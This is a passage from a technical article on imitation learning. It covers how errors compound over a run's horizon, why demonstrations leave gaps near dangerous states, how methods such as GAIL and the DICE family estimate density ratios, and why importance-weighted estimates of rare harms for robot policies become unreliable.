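Their proof uses a problem in which each ordinary state has one right action, and every other action leads to a bad state that the learner can never leave. After a right action, the environment draws the next state afresh. All but one of the ordinary states have probability 1/(N + 1), so at any given step each of these is missing from all N demonstrations about 37% of the time. The learner has to guess there, which makes its error rate at least of order |S|/N. Substituting that rate for ε in T²ε gives the result, so runs that are twice as long need four times as many demonstrations for the same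 guarantee. Cloning achieves the same order when the demonstrator is deterministic, so in the worst case no method improves on it by more than a constant factor.

Querying the expert doesn't help on this problem. Once the learner departs from the expert's action, it is in the bad state, where it can learn nothing more about the other states. The learner therefore gets the most information by following the expert at every step, which only produces another demonstration.

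Knowing how the environment responds to actions helps. Given exact transition probabilities and a deterministic expert, Rajaraman and colleagues reduce the loss to order |S|T^(3/2)/N by copying the expert wherever a recording exists and matching distributions only on runs that have passed through an unrecorded state. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) gives a linear bound, of order εT, for methods that match the expert's average rewards, and it applies even to cliff problems. Here ε measures the mismatch over the learner's own behaviour, so it already includes any drift, and making ε small usually requires running the policy.

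### Which assumptions remove the horizon, and which make it worse

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that ordinary cloning with the logarithmic loss can avoid quadratic growth. They assume that the demonstrator is deterministic and is one of |Π| candidate policies. With n recorded runs, the loss is then at most

8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n

with probability at least 1 − δ, where R is the largest total reward that a run can yield. The horizon T doesn't appear. Their proof looks at whole runs. Two runs under the same conditions coincide until the learner first disagrees with the demonstrator, so the chance of any disagreement is the same whether one follows the learner or the demonstrator. The logarithmic loss keeps that chance small for the whole run, and a disagreement can cost at most R.

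The loss can still depend on T through R or |Π|. If every step can earn a reward of 1, R equals T and the loss grows linearly with T. If the policy also has a separate rule for each step, log|Π| grows with T and the loss grows quadratically again, as in the cliff problem. A neural network that uses the same parameters at every step avoids this second factor of T.

The theorem can be applied to a single catastrophe by setting R = 1. For a policy that takes 1,000 bits to specify, guaranteeing with 95% confidence that the risk exceeds the demonstrator's by at most one percentage point would require about 557,000 demonstrated runs. Lowering that margin to one in a million would require about 5.6 billion. These numbers don't depend on the horizon, but rare harms still require enormous datasets.

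People don't act identically every time, and Foster and colleagues prove that when the demonstrator's actions are partly random, the number of runs needed can again grow as T², even if the learner can query the demonstrator. If the candidate policies don't include the demonstrator's, the remaining error can again be multiplied by the horizon. In their experiments, loss didn't increase with the horizon on a simulated walker or an Atari game. However, the imitator had the same network architecture as the expert, so by design these tests covered the easier case, in which the candidate policies include the expert's. Loss did increase on a bracket-matching language task, where longer sequences need a more complex policy.

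The argument fails at an earlier step when actions are continuous. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) note in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a learner can estimate a smooth control function ever more accurately and still almost never output exactly the right number. A steering angle that is off by a thousandth of a degree counts as a full disagreement, so bounds on the chance of disagreement are uninformative.

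Small errors can provably grow exponentially, even when disturbances in the system die out by themselves and the demonstrator is smooth and deterministic. In this setting, any smooth policy of a simple kind, including one with fixed random noise, can have an execution error at least proportional to 1.05^T times the achievable training error, up to a ceiling, where T is the number of steps. That factor is about 130 over 100 steps and about 17,000 over 200. If disturbances don't die out by themselves, the factor can be 2^T, and no choice of policy or offline algorithm avoids it.

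The construction is an extreme case of missing support. Two systems respond identically along the line where the demonstrations lie and differently away from it. A smooth policy that copies the demonstrator on the line must make at least one of the systems unstable off the line, and the learner can't tell from the data which system is real. An early error in another part of the state space pushes the learner off the line, and each later step enlarges the deviation. In a simulation of this problem, random actions did better than every learned policy, and the cloned policy's error in operation rose during training while its error on held-out demonstrations fell.

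The first result does not apply to more complex policies. Simchowitz and colleagues got better performance from diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, and from action chunking, which carries out several actions before observing the state again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies chunking together with deliberately varied demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that varied data can be enough without a complex policy, because plain behavior cloning avoids exponential error growth if the demonstrator stabilizes the system and the demonstrated states are sufficiently spread out.

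The table compares these worst cases when every step can cost up to 1.

| Assumptions | Demonstrations needed for a fixed total error |
|---|---|
| Finite states, a separate rule for each step, permanent mistakes | grow as T² |
| Deterministic demonstrator among the candidates, one rule for all steps | grow as T |
| The same, with a randomising demonstrator | grow as T² |
| Continuous actions, unknown dynamics, simple smooth policy, narrow data | grow exponentially |
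| Continuous actions, smooth policy, well-spread data | grow polynomially |

### Drift in recent robot policies

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning*, tested robot policies trained only on stationary targets. The demonstrations included many robot positions and many target positions, but late in a run each robot position appeared only with the target position the robot was approaching. Moving the target partway through therefore produced combinations missing from the data. On a grasping task, the researchers measured how far the planned grasp shifted when the target did, where 1 is a full adjustment. The average fell from 0.885 at the start to 0.063 after 48 actions. On a task with two bottles, moving the target after 24 actions cut success from 100% to 66.7% for one model and 72.9% for another. Both models still succeeded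 when the target stayed put, so testing only with stationary targets would have missed the problem.

How much harm an error does also depends on when it happens. *DyQ-VLA* (2026) reports a test in which a robot recovered from a small offset added to its action at one step but failed when the same offset was added at another. A single number for drift can obscure this difference. *Memory Retrieval in Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Robot Control* (2026) compares a policy's actions with those of its demonstrators and finds a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.06 for one design and 0.07 for another. Because the comparison pools actions across states, it would not detect a policy that takes the right mix of actions in the wrong states.

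### Why careful demonstrators leave gaps near danger

Skilled demonstrators avoid getting close to failure and correct their mistakes early. If developers then keep only successful recordings, they remove most of the remaining near-failures. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) likewise observes that ordinary demonstrations of robot manipulation rarely include the states in which a robot needs to recover.

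A more skilled demonstrator widens the gap between the policy's measured error and its error when it runs on its own. Suppose a better demonstrator visits the edge on one step in 10,000, while the learned policy still goes there on one in 50. The weight at the edge rises from 20 to 200. If the policy is wrong at every edge step, its measured error falls tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.0001, but it still errs on 2% of its own steps, so the robot is no safer. The edge is also where u is likely to be largest, because a mistake there is hard to undo.

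Developers can cover some of the states missing from the demonstrations by deliberately collecting recoveries. In *RaC* (2025), a person takes over when failure looks imminent, moves the robot back to a familiar state and then completes the subtask. The method was motivated by success rates on difficult tasks that levelled off well below 100% even with thousands of expert demonstrations. *Recova* (2026) reports that fine-tuning with DAgger raised average success on its manipulation tasks from 23.8% to 77.5%, and that adding separate recovery skills raised it to 87.5%. On one task, people took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and none of seven in the fourth. With only seven episodes, zero takeovers is compatible with a true takeover rate of about 35% at 95% confidence, and none of these figures can show whether a harm occurs once in thousands of runs.

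Other results are weaker. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), an entry in a simulated household robotics competition, started its scripted recoveries from saved states of failed runs, so every example began in a state the policy had reached. Success on one task rose from about 50% to between 60% and 75%. On another task, human corrections raised the average score from 0.267 to 0.367, but the increase was not statistically significant. Further training of the base policy later closed most of the gap without recovery data.

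Cost and safety limit how much recovery data developers can collect. *EgoRecovery* (2026) found that people could record recoveries with their own hands about ten times as fast as with a robot. Where real failures are too dangerous, *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* describes using a learned model of the world to alter successful recordings into artificial failures and corrections. Those examples are only as good as the model's predictions near the failure, where it may have little training data. A robot can't recover from a fall that destroys it, so the useful examples show it turning back just before the edge. To collect them, someone has to take the robot that close or simulate the approach accurately.

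## How do imitation methods estimate the ratio, and where does the estimate fail?

The calculations so far treated d_D and d_L as known, but developers have only sampled steps from the demonstrator and, if they can run it, the learned policy. Most methods use a classifier to estimate the ratio directly because, as Arenz and Neumann (2020) point out in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, this is easier than estimating each density separately and dividing.

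### A classifier as a ratio estimator

Developers pool equal numbers of steps from the demonstrator and the learned policy and train a classifier c(s, a) to output the probability that a step came from the demonstrator. Training maximises the average of log c over the demonstrator's steps plus the average of log(1 − c) over the learner's. The best possible classifier is

c = d_D/(d_D + d_L), so c/(1 − c) = d_D/d_L = 1/w.

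At the robot's edge, c is 0.001/0.021, or about 0.048, and c/(1 − c) is 0.05, the reciprocal of the weight of 20. If the pool contains ten times as many demonstration steps as learner steps, c/(1 − c) is ten times too high, and developers have to divide it by ten.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) alternates small updates to this classifier, called the discriminator, with small updates to the policy, and computes the policy's reward from the discriminator's output. The reward for the Jensen–Shannon divergence is −log(1 − c), and the reward for KL(d_L ‖ d_D) is log c − log(1 − c), which equals −log w. Each round needs new steps from the current policy. Arenz and Neumann warn that the reward is specific to the policy that produced those steps and can quickly become invalid after a large update, and that the ratio is hard to estimate where neither the policy nor the demonstrator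 goes.

Small samples can make the estimate inaccurate even in states that both the learner and the demonstrator visit. With 1,000 independent steps from each source, the learner has about 20 edge steps, while the demonstrator has none with probability 37%, one with probability 37%, two with probability 18% and more with probability 8%. A classifier that only counts steps would estimate the weight as infinity, 20, 10 or less than 7, respectively. A neural network would smooth these counts using nearby states, so its estimate at the edge would depend partly on how similar the edge looks to the path.

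### The density chasm

If two samples barely overlap, a classifier can separate them almost perfectly, and the data hardly constrain the ratio. Suppose no learner step resembles any demonstration step. A classifier that sets the log ratio to 10 for one sample and −10 for the other has an average loss of about 0.00005 per step. Using 20 and −20 instead lowers the loss to about 0.000000002. The implied ratios are about 22,000 and 485 million, but the losses are so close that training barely favors one over the other. *Classification Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that the network's parameters practically stop updating at this point, even if the network has learned little about the data.

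*Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) calls this gap a density chasm. In its experiments, classifiers typically estimated the ratio well when the KL divergence was below about 20 nats, but were often severely inaccurate at much larger divergences. Finite sampling alone caused this inaccuracy, even in one dimension with a model that could represent the true ratio exactly. In that test, an exponential increase in sample size reduced the error only linearly.

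The robot's KL divergence of 0.046 is far below 20 nats. A new policy that wanders at random can start with a much larger divergence, and divergence also adds up over the steps when whole runs are compared. If a policy's choice of action diverges from the demonstrator's by 0.05 nats at each step, the divergence over a 500-step run is 25 nats. But a small divergence doesn't make the estimate reliable at the edge, because visits to the edge are too rare to contribute much to the total divergence.

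*Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) suggests plotting the estimated log ratios separately for the two samples as a quick check. Histograms that don't overlap indicate little shared support. For the robot, the histograms would overlap except for a small bar containing 2% of the learner's steps, so this check detects a general mismatch better than a rare, dangerous one.

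### Crossing the chasm in small steps

Telescoping replaces one difficult comparison with several easier ones. Developers construct intermediate distributions p_1, p_2 and so on between d_L and d_D, train a classifier on each neighbouring pair, and multiply the results:

d_L/d_D = (d_L/p_1) × (p_1/p_2) × … × (p_K/d_D).

If two bell curves of equal width are 80 nats apart, three evenly spaced curves between them leave four gaps of only 5 nats each. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) explains that the intermediate distributions must be close enough together that no single comparison spans a large gap.

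The original method trains a separate classifier network for each gap, and as *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) points out, using only a few does not fully close the chasm. In adversarial imitation, developers would also have to update every classifier whenever the policy changed. Each classifier trains on samples from its own two neighbouring distributions, but the final calculation evaluates all of them at the same point, which may be unlike any of the training samples for most of them.

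Later methods use a continuous path of distributions and integrate the rate of change of the log density along it. Numerical integration usually takes a lot of computation, so *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) replaces it with a single-step approximation. All these methods address thin overlap, but if the demonstrator never visits the edge, the last factor, p_K/d_D, has a zero denominator there, however many steps the path has.

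### ValueDICE: removing the learner's samples

GAIL needs fresh experience, so it can't be used where trial runs are expensive or dangerous. Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, rewrote the objective so that it needs no samples from the learned policy's distribution. Their method is called ValueDICE, where DICE stands for distribution correction estimation.

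It starts from KL(d_L ‖ d_D). A standard identity, the Donsker–Varadhan representation, turns the divergence into a search over functions x(s, a):

−KL(d_L ‖ d_D) = min over x of { log Σ d_D e^x − Σ d_L x }.

The best x is log w, plus any constant. Substituting x = log w makes the first term log Σ d_D w = log 1 = 0 and the second −Σ d_L log w, which is the negative of the divergence. For the robot, this x is −0.06 on the open path, 0.26 in the passage and 3.0 at the edge.

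The second term still averages over d_L. To remove it, ValueDICE writes x as the difference between a new function ν at one step and its discounted expected value at the next:

x(s, a) = ν(s, a) − γ E[ν(s′, a′)].

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the learned policy would take there. Averaging x over d_L gives

(1 − γ) Σ γ^t E[ν(s_t, a_t) − γ ν(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

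Each subtracted term cancels the positive term of the following step, and only (1 − γ) E[ν(s_0, a_0)] remains. The full problem is then

max over π, min over ν of { log Σ d_D e^(ν(s,a) − γE[ν(s′,a′)]) − (1 − γ) E[ν(s_0, a_0)] }.

The formula needs only demonstration steps, the states that follow them, starting states and the actions the current policy would choose there. At the optimum, ν(s, a) is the discounted sum of future log weights, so an action has a high ν if it leads to states the learner visits too often. The policy update lowers ν directly, without a separate reinforcement learning stage.

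The change of variables assumes that log w is bounded, and missing support violates that assumption. Kostrikov and colleagues state this condition in a footnote. A developer with only demonstrations can't check it, because doing so requires knowing where the learned policy goes.

The demonstrations may also be few and similar, so Kostrikov and colleagues mix in a fraction α of replay data, meaning stored experience from earlier versions of the policy. With d_R for the replay distribution, the method then matches

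(1 − α) d_L + α d_R to (1 − α) d_D + α d_R.

A perfect match still requires d_L = d_D, but the mixture adds states outside the demonstrations, where the policy can learn how to return. With the paper's α of 0.1, and replay data that include the edge as often as the learner visits it, the robot's ratio at the edge falls from 20 to 6.9. If the demonstrator never goes there, the ratio is 10 instead of infinity. This weakens safety because the corresponding penalty, log 10, is only 2.3. An imperfectly trained policy can therefore keep visiting a place without demonstrations for a finite penalty, which the original objective would not allow.

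In a small test, states formed a ring and the demonstrations covered only three of them. ValueDICE learned to head back towards the demonstrated states from everywhere on the ring. On simulated locomotion with one expert trajectory, it performed at least as well as DAC, an earlier replay-based method, on all but one task. DAC trains its discriminator on replay data instead of the learner's current steps, which removes the guarantee that an optimal policy matches the expert.

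### What demonstrations alone can't supply

The ring result depends on the objective including states outside the demonstrations. Experiments by Li and colleagues show that without those states, ValueDICE behaves much like behavioural cloning. They also prove that when γ = 0, the cloning policy is one of the optimal solutions to ValueDICE's objective. They expect the same for larger γ but have no proof.

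Kostrikov and colleagues reported that ValueDICE beat cloning offline with one trajectory. Li and colleagues trace the difference to regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting a small dataset too closely. ValueDICE did poorly without its regulariser, and cloning with one did about as well as ValueDICE. The apparent advantage therefore didn't come from estimating the ratio.

Gaps in the recordings caused a more serious failure. Li and colleagues kept only about one step in 20 from each of ten expert trajectories and let the learner interact with the environment. ValueDICE failed, while DAC still worked despite its weaker theory. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable optimisation, because ValueDICE lacks the slowly updated copy of the value function that DAC uses to stabilise training. Real robot logs can have similar gaps, and the value at s′ then often has no demonstration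 of its own to constrain it.

### Adding data of mixed quality

Another way to cover more states is to use auxiliary data, d_U, such as old logs or the runs of unskilled operators. *CEIL* (2023) states the objective of DemoDICE, an early method of this kind, as maximising

−KL(d_L ‖ d_D) − α KL(d_L ‖ d_U).

Here α sets how strongly the policy must stay near the auxiliary data. Multiplying and dividing by d_U inside the first logarithm turns the objective into

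Σ d_L log(d_D/d_U) − (1 + α) KL(d_L ‖ d_U).

The new ratio, d_D/d_U, compares two fixed datasets, so one classifier can estimate it before policy training. Its logarithm acts as a reward. *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (2026) describes DemoDICE's three stages: train the classifier, fit a value function to its reward, then clone the logged actions, giving more weight to the better ones. SMODICE, from *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching* (2022), compares only states, so it can learn from demonstrations without recorded actions.

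Suppose the robot's developers have an auxiliary log from careless operators.

| Region | Demonstrations, d_D | Auxiliary log, d_U | d_D/d_U | Reward, log(d_D/d_U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open path | 0.899 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| Narrow passage | 0.100 | 0.30 | 0.33 | −1.10 |
| Dangerous edge | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.01 | −4.6 |

The careless log is useful here because it contains many edge steps for the classifier to compare with the demonstrations. It also records which actions lead to the edge.

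These methods assume coverage, meaning that d_U is above zero wherever d_D is. If the careless operators never used the narrow passage, d_D/d_U would be undefined there, and KL(d_L ‖ d_U) would be infinite for any policy that went through it, so the objective would rule out a route the demonstrator takes 10% of the time. In practice the classifier would separate the passage perfectly and assign it a large, arbitrary reward, and reinforcement learning would then optimize the policy for that erroneous reward. Coverage can also hold when neither dataset visits the dangerous states at the edge, and the classifier's output there is then a guess.

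*Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations via Relaxed Distribution Matching* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) argues that DemoDICE keeps the policy too close to poor data. In the table above, even a perfect copy of the demonstrator has a divergence of 0.25 from the auxiliary log. Lowering α weakens the penalty on this divergence but makes it easier for the policy to leave the data. The paper's method, RelaxDICE, penalises the ratio d_L/d_U only where it exceeds a chosen limit. With a limit of 1.5, a perfect copy of the demonstrator incurs no penalty. Across 22 settings with highly suboptimal auxiliary data, RelaxDICE beat the best earlier method by more than 30% on average.

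The limit is relative to the auxiliary data, so it offers little protection on its own. A policy whose ratio d_L/d_U never exceeds 1.5 could still spend 15% of its time at the edge, because the careless operators spent 10% there. Only the demonstration term discourages this. *DexDICE* (2026) uses two experts to try to reconcile safety with performance.

### Attempts to do without coverage

*Dual RL* (Sikchi, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) introduces ReCOIL, which mixes auxiliary data into both of the distributions it compares, much as ValueDICE does with replay data. ReCOIL matches β d_L + (1 − β) d_U to β d_D + (1 − β) d_U, for a fixed β between 0 and 1. The match is exact only when d_L = d_D, whatever the auxiliary data contain. The demonstrated passage has positive probability in the target even if it never appears in the auxiliary log. ReCOIL learns a score that is high on demonstrations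 and low on auxiliary data, without a separate classifier. A consistency condition carries information back from later steps to earlier ones.

Mixing two distributions makes their ratio easier to estimate but less informative about gaps in overlap. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) divides one distribution by an equal mixture of both, which caps the ratio at 2. At the robot's edge, d_L divided by such a mixture is 1.90 if the demonstrator goes there one step in a thousand and 2 if the demonstrator never does. A small estimation error would hide the difference between thin overlap and missing support. ReCOIL also has no data for places that appear in neither dataset.

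Sikchi and colleagues gave each method one expert demonstration and a large auxiliary dataset with some unlabelled expert runs mixed in. Some of their average scores were:

| Task and auxiliary data | SMODICE | ReCOIL | Cloning all the data | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated runner, random behaviour plus 200 expert runs | 80.2 | 80.2 | 2.3 | 88.8 |
| Simulated runner, random behaviour plus 30 expert runs | 2.3 | 76.9 | 2.2 | 88.8 |
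| Simulated walker, random behaviour plus 30 expert runs | 107.2 | 83.2 | 0.7 | 106.9 |
| Robot hand with hammer, human recordings plus expert runs | −0.1 | 125.2 | 122.6 | 125.7 |

SMODICE performed very poorly on the runner when expert runs became scarce, as the coverage argument predicts, but it outperformed ReCOIL on the walker. On the hammer task, plain cloning of all the data nearly matched ReCOIL, so SMODICE's poor result there was not due to a lack of information in the data. Sikchi and colleagues suggest that SMODICE's classifier overfits in such high-dimensional tasks. Because the auxiliary data contained expert runs, these settings tested thin coverage more than missing coverage.

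*Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (Qu, Li and Zhang, 2026) replaces the ratio with a distance. Qu, Li and Zhang argue that d_D/d_U is close to zero for almost everything unlike the demonstrations, so it can't distinguish behavior that is nearly expert from behavior that is far from it. Their method trains a diffusion model on the auxiliary trajectories and uses the model's internal representation to turn each 32-step segment into a point. A segment's reward falls with the logarithm of its distance from the nearest expert segments, and an ordinary offline reinforcement learning algorithm then trains on those rewards.

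With 30 expert runs in the auxiliary data, the new distance-based method scored 89.7 on the simulated runner, compared with 48.3 for DILO, a recent ratio-based method, and 2.6 for SMODICE. But the same reward scored only 5.8 with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, so the distance can't explain the whole improvement. On a door-opening task whose auxiliary data came partly from a cloned policy, DILO scored 100.9 and the distance-based method 11.2. Benchmark results also vary between papers. With 30 expert runs on the walker, SMODICE averaged 107.2 in tests by Sikchi and colleagues. In tests by Qu and colleagues with nominally the same setting, it averaged 17.0, with a standard deviation of 35.7.

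A distance has a different safety weakness from a ratio: it may barely distinguish the last safe step on a path from the first step over the edge, because the two can be very close together. Comparing segments of motion helps if the motions leading to those steps differ, but the reward's penalty for leaving the demonstrations is still limited.

### When the recordings misstate the demonstrator's frequencies

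All these methods treat the demonstrations as a fair sample of how often the demonstrator visits each place. But recordings are often skewed, for example because a sensor fails in hot weather or because developers keep only short segments. Deliberately adding recoveries also skews the sample. If 5% of the recorded steps are then near the edge, exact matching requires the robot to spend 5% of its time there, even though the demonstrator spends 0.1%.

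Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, keep the recorded actions but stop trusting the recorded frequencies. Their method, DrilDICE, solves

min over π, max over d of { Σ d × (error of π) − α D(d ‖ recorded distribution) }.

The inner step searches for the state distribution d on which the policy does worst, and the outer step improves the policy on d. The divergence D penalizes d for differing from the recordings, and the flow constraint requires d to be a distribution that some policy could produce. Without the penalty and the constraint, the inner step could put all its weight on one difficult state.

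In a grid of four rooms, Seo and colleagues raised one room's share of the data from 8.9% to 40%. In the worst quarter of episodes, cloning scored 55.3, DemoDICE without auxiliary data scored 59.6 and DrilDICE scored 80.2. A control that used the policy's best case under the same flow constraint scored 76.8, which suggests that the constraint accounts for much of the gain in this small problem. On simulated locomotion, the same control generally did much worse than cloning, so worst-case weighting clearly mattered there.

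When recordings came unevenly from different times in a run, DrilDICE had the highest average score in 11 of 12 settings. But on the simulated runner, every method scored below 6 out of 100 when most recorded steps came from the middle or end of the run. Although reweighting can correct the frequencies of recorded steps, it can't supply steps missing from the start of the run.

### A good policy with a wrong cost estimate

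*Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several recent DICE methods can't estimate the learned policy's expected cost by reweighting logged costs with the ratio they learn, d_L/d_U. DICE methods seem well suited to safety because this reweighting should give that expected cost.

The problem comes from a common shortcut called a semi-gradient, which treats the value of the next state as fixed when training adjusts the value of the current one. This makes learning more stable in large problems, but the value function no longer enforces the flow constraint. Kim and colleagues prove that the resulting correction averages to 1 over the logged actions in every state. It therefore equals the action part of the ratio, π_L(a|s)/π_U(a|s), and omits the state part, d_L(s)/d_U(s). Related methods return a multiple of the action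 part or something between the two ratios.

Suppose the log contains only the robot's demonstrations, and the learned policy acts exactly as the demonstrator does at the edge. The action part of the ratio is then 1 at the edge, so the estimated edge rate is the rate in the log, 0.001 × 1 = 0.001. The true rate is 0.02, because the policy's earlier mistakes on the open path bring the robot to the edge 20 times as often as in the demonstrations. The estimate leaves out this drift, which is what makes imitation dangerous.

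The error is easy to overlook because the policy can still be good. The final stage clones logged actions using the learned weights. Only the relative weights of actions within each state matter at this stage, so leaving out the state part does no harm. Developers could therefore see strong task performance and wrongly trust the cost estimate from the same training run.

Kim and colleagues correct the estimate with a second optimisation, which holds the action part fixed and solves for the state part that satisfies the flow constraint. They then multiply the two parts. On three simulated locomotion tasks, this reduced the typical error in estimated return from 90.6 to 20.7, from 87.6 to 26.4 and from 111.6 to 9.2. Their full algorithm, CORSDICE, uses the corrected estimate to adjust a penalty on cost during training. It was the only method in their main comparison to keep average cost below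 the limit on all 38 benchmark tasks. Each average came from 100 runs, 20 for each of five training seeds, which is too few to measure rare harms.

The repair also can't assign weight to states missing from the log, so if the log contains no edge steps, the estimated edge cost is zero. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* notes that estimators of this kind also don't capture hitting probabilities, such as the chance that the robot reaches the edge at least once during a run.

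## Why do estimates from reweighted data become unreliable?

Off-policy evaluation uses data from one policy to estimate how another would behave. Even if developers know the weight w exactly, and so avoid the estimation errors described above, they still have to apply it to a limited number of recordings. Where there is little overlap, the resulting estimate can be far from the true value.

### The variance of a weighted average

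From n independent demonstration steps, the importance-weighted estimate of the average of h under the learned policy is

(1/n) Σ w(s_i, a_i) h(s_i, a_i), summed over i = 1, …, n.

Its expected value is correct as long as the demonstrations cover everything the learned policy does. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give its variance, which in the notation used here is

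(1/n) [Σ d_D w² h² − (Σ d_L h)²].

The first term in the brackets contains the square of the weight. If h lies between −1 and 1, this term is at most the mean squared weight, Σ d_D w², which equals one plus the chi-square divergence. For the robot, the mean squared weight is 1.373.

To estimate how often the robot is at the edge, let h be 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The first term is then 0.001 × 20² = 0.4, and subtracting 0.02² leaves 0.3996. With 500 steps, the estimate has a standard deviation of √(0.3996/500), or about 0.028, which is larger than the true rate of 0.02. Reducing the standard deviation to a tenth of the true rate would take about 100,000 steps. The same 500 steps would estimate the share of time in the narrow passage, 0.13, with a standard deviation of only 0.017, so whether a dataset is adequate depends on the quantity being estimated.

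Each edge step among the 500 adds 20/500 = 0.04 to the estimate, so the estimate can never equal 0.02. The last column below gives the usual 95% confidence interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the standard error calculated from the same data.

| Edge steps among 500 | Probability | Estimated edge rate | Usual 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 0 | 0 to 0 |
| 1 | 30% | 0.04 | −0.04 to 0.12 |
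| 2 | 8% | 0.08 | −0.03 to 0.19 |
| 3 | 1.3% | 0.12 | −0.02 to 0.26 |

In the most likely case, the developers see no edge steps and calculate both a rate and a standard error of zero. Their 95% confidence interval contains the true rate only about 39% of the time. With 5,000 steps, that would be about 87%.

Running the robot itself for about 4,900 steps would give the same accuracy as reweighting 100,000 recorded steps, but the robot would spend about 98 of those steps at the edge, so developers prefer to reweight. Real recordings are also less informative than the same number of independent steps. If each visit to the edge lasts ten steps, the roughly 100 edge steps in 100,000 recorded steps come from only about ten separate visits.

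### Reweighting whole runs

The weight d_L/d_D includes a state part, which developers can rarely calculate. For a complete run of T steps they don't need it. The probability of a run multiplies the policy's action probabilities by the environment's transition probabilities, and the environment is the same for both policies, so its part cancels:

W = Π π_L(a_t|s_t)/π_D(a_t|s_t), multiplied over t = 1, …, T.

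This needs only the two policies' action probabilities, but the variance grows quickly with T. If the ratio at each step were an independent draw, the mean squared value of W would be the mean squared ratio for one step, raised to the power T. Chen and colleagues write this as (1 + χ²)^T in their survey of trajectory ratios. With the robot's 1.373 as an illustrative value for one step, the result is about 564 after 20 steps, 7.6 million after 50 and 6 × 10¹³ after 100. In a real run the steps depend on one another, which changes the rate of growth, but the growth is usually still exponential.

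The average of W over demonstration runs should be 1. With 500 runs of 20 steps, its standard deviation is √(563/500), or about 1.06, yet in about nine datasets out of ten the average would be near 0.94, give or take 0.09. The variance is so large because W² has a mean of 564, most of which comes from runs with about six edge steps. The demonstrator would produce a run with exactly six only about once in 26 trillion runs. About one dataset in ten contains a run with two edge steps, and that run adds more than 0.5 to the average.

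### How many samples are enough?

Variance can therefore overstate how much data a typical estimate needs. Chatterjee and Diaconis look instead at the size of the error that usually occurs, and find that the required number of samples is roughly

n ≈ exp(KL(d_L ‖ d_D)).

When whole runs are reweighted, the divergence is between the distributions of whole runs. The law comes from the logarithm of the weight, whose average under the learned policy is the KL divergence. If that logarithm usually stays within about s of its average, exp(KL + a few times s) samples are enough, but exp(KL − a few times s) are too few.

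Suppose the demonstrator turns left half the time at each of 100 junctions, while the learned policy turns left 70% of the time. The KL divergence over the run is 8.2 nats and s, the standard deviation of the log weight, is about 3.9, so the threshold is around 3,700 runs, within a factor of about 50 in either direction. The mean squared weight is 1.16¹⁰⁰, or about 2.8 million, so a sample size based on the variance would be hundreds of times larger than the threshold.

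Below the threshold, the estimate errs in a particular direction because the sample is missing the runs that account for most of the learned policy's probability. The average weight, which should be 1, is usually too low. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n, but this does not change the threshold.

The law gives the scale at which estimates begin to work, not the number of samples for a chosen accuracy. With n = exp(KL + t), Chatterjee and Diaconis bound the average absolute error by

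‖h‖ [e^(−t/4) + 2 √P(log w > KL + t/2)],

where ‖h‖ is the square root of the average of h² under the learned policy, and the probability P is also under that policy. As *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) points out, the first term shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as many samples. The second term is small only if the log weight stays close to its average. For the robot's 20-step runs it does not, because the KL divergence is 0.93 nats and s is 1.9. The law would suggest that two or three runs are enough, and nobody should believe it.

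It is more informative for long runs made of many similar steps. For the 500-step runs mentioned earlier, with a divergence of 25 nats, the threshold is about 72 billion runs.

A small absolute error is also the wrong goal for rare harms, since an estimate of zero has an absolute error of only 0.02 at the robot's edge. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a separate result for errors relative to the true probability of an event A. The exponent becomes the KL divergence from the demonstrations to the learned policy's behaviour inside A. At the edge, treated as a single place, this is log(1/0.001), so the threshold is 1,000 steps regardless of the weight, which is when the developers can expect one edge step in their data. Reducing the standard deviation to 10% of the true probability takes a hundred times as many steps.

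*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) derives its sample sizes from the chi-square divergence, which can be far larger than the exponential of the KL divergence. This doesn't conflict with the KL law, because the two results treat rare, large errors differently. The chi-square results cover the worst-case mean squared error over bounded functions, where a huge overshoot in one dataset out of a million still counts heavily, while it hardly matters in the KL law. *Beyond exponential tilting* gives a case where the mean squared error is infinite but the KL divergence, and so the threshold, is finite.

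Developers can't calculate the threshold from their own data, because the KL divergence depends on how the learned policy behaves in places the data miss. They can't rely on the estimated variance instead. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that, however far apart the two distributions are, the estimated variance will very probably fall below any chosen tolerance by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance. That sample size can be enormous, so the theorem matters mainly in principle. But when they simulated an example with the same probabilities as the 100 junctions, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small up to a million samples, which made the estimate look settled when it wasn't.

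### Slow rates and misleading confidence intervals

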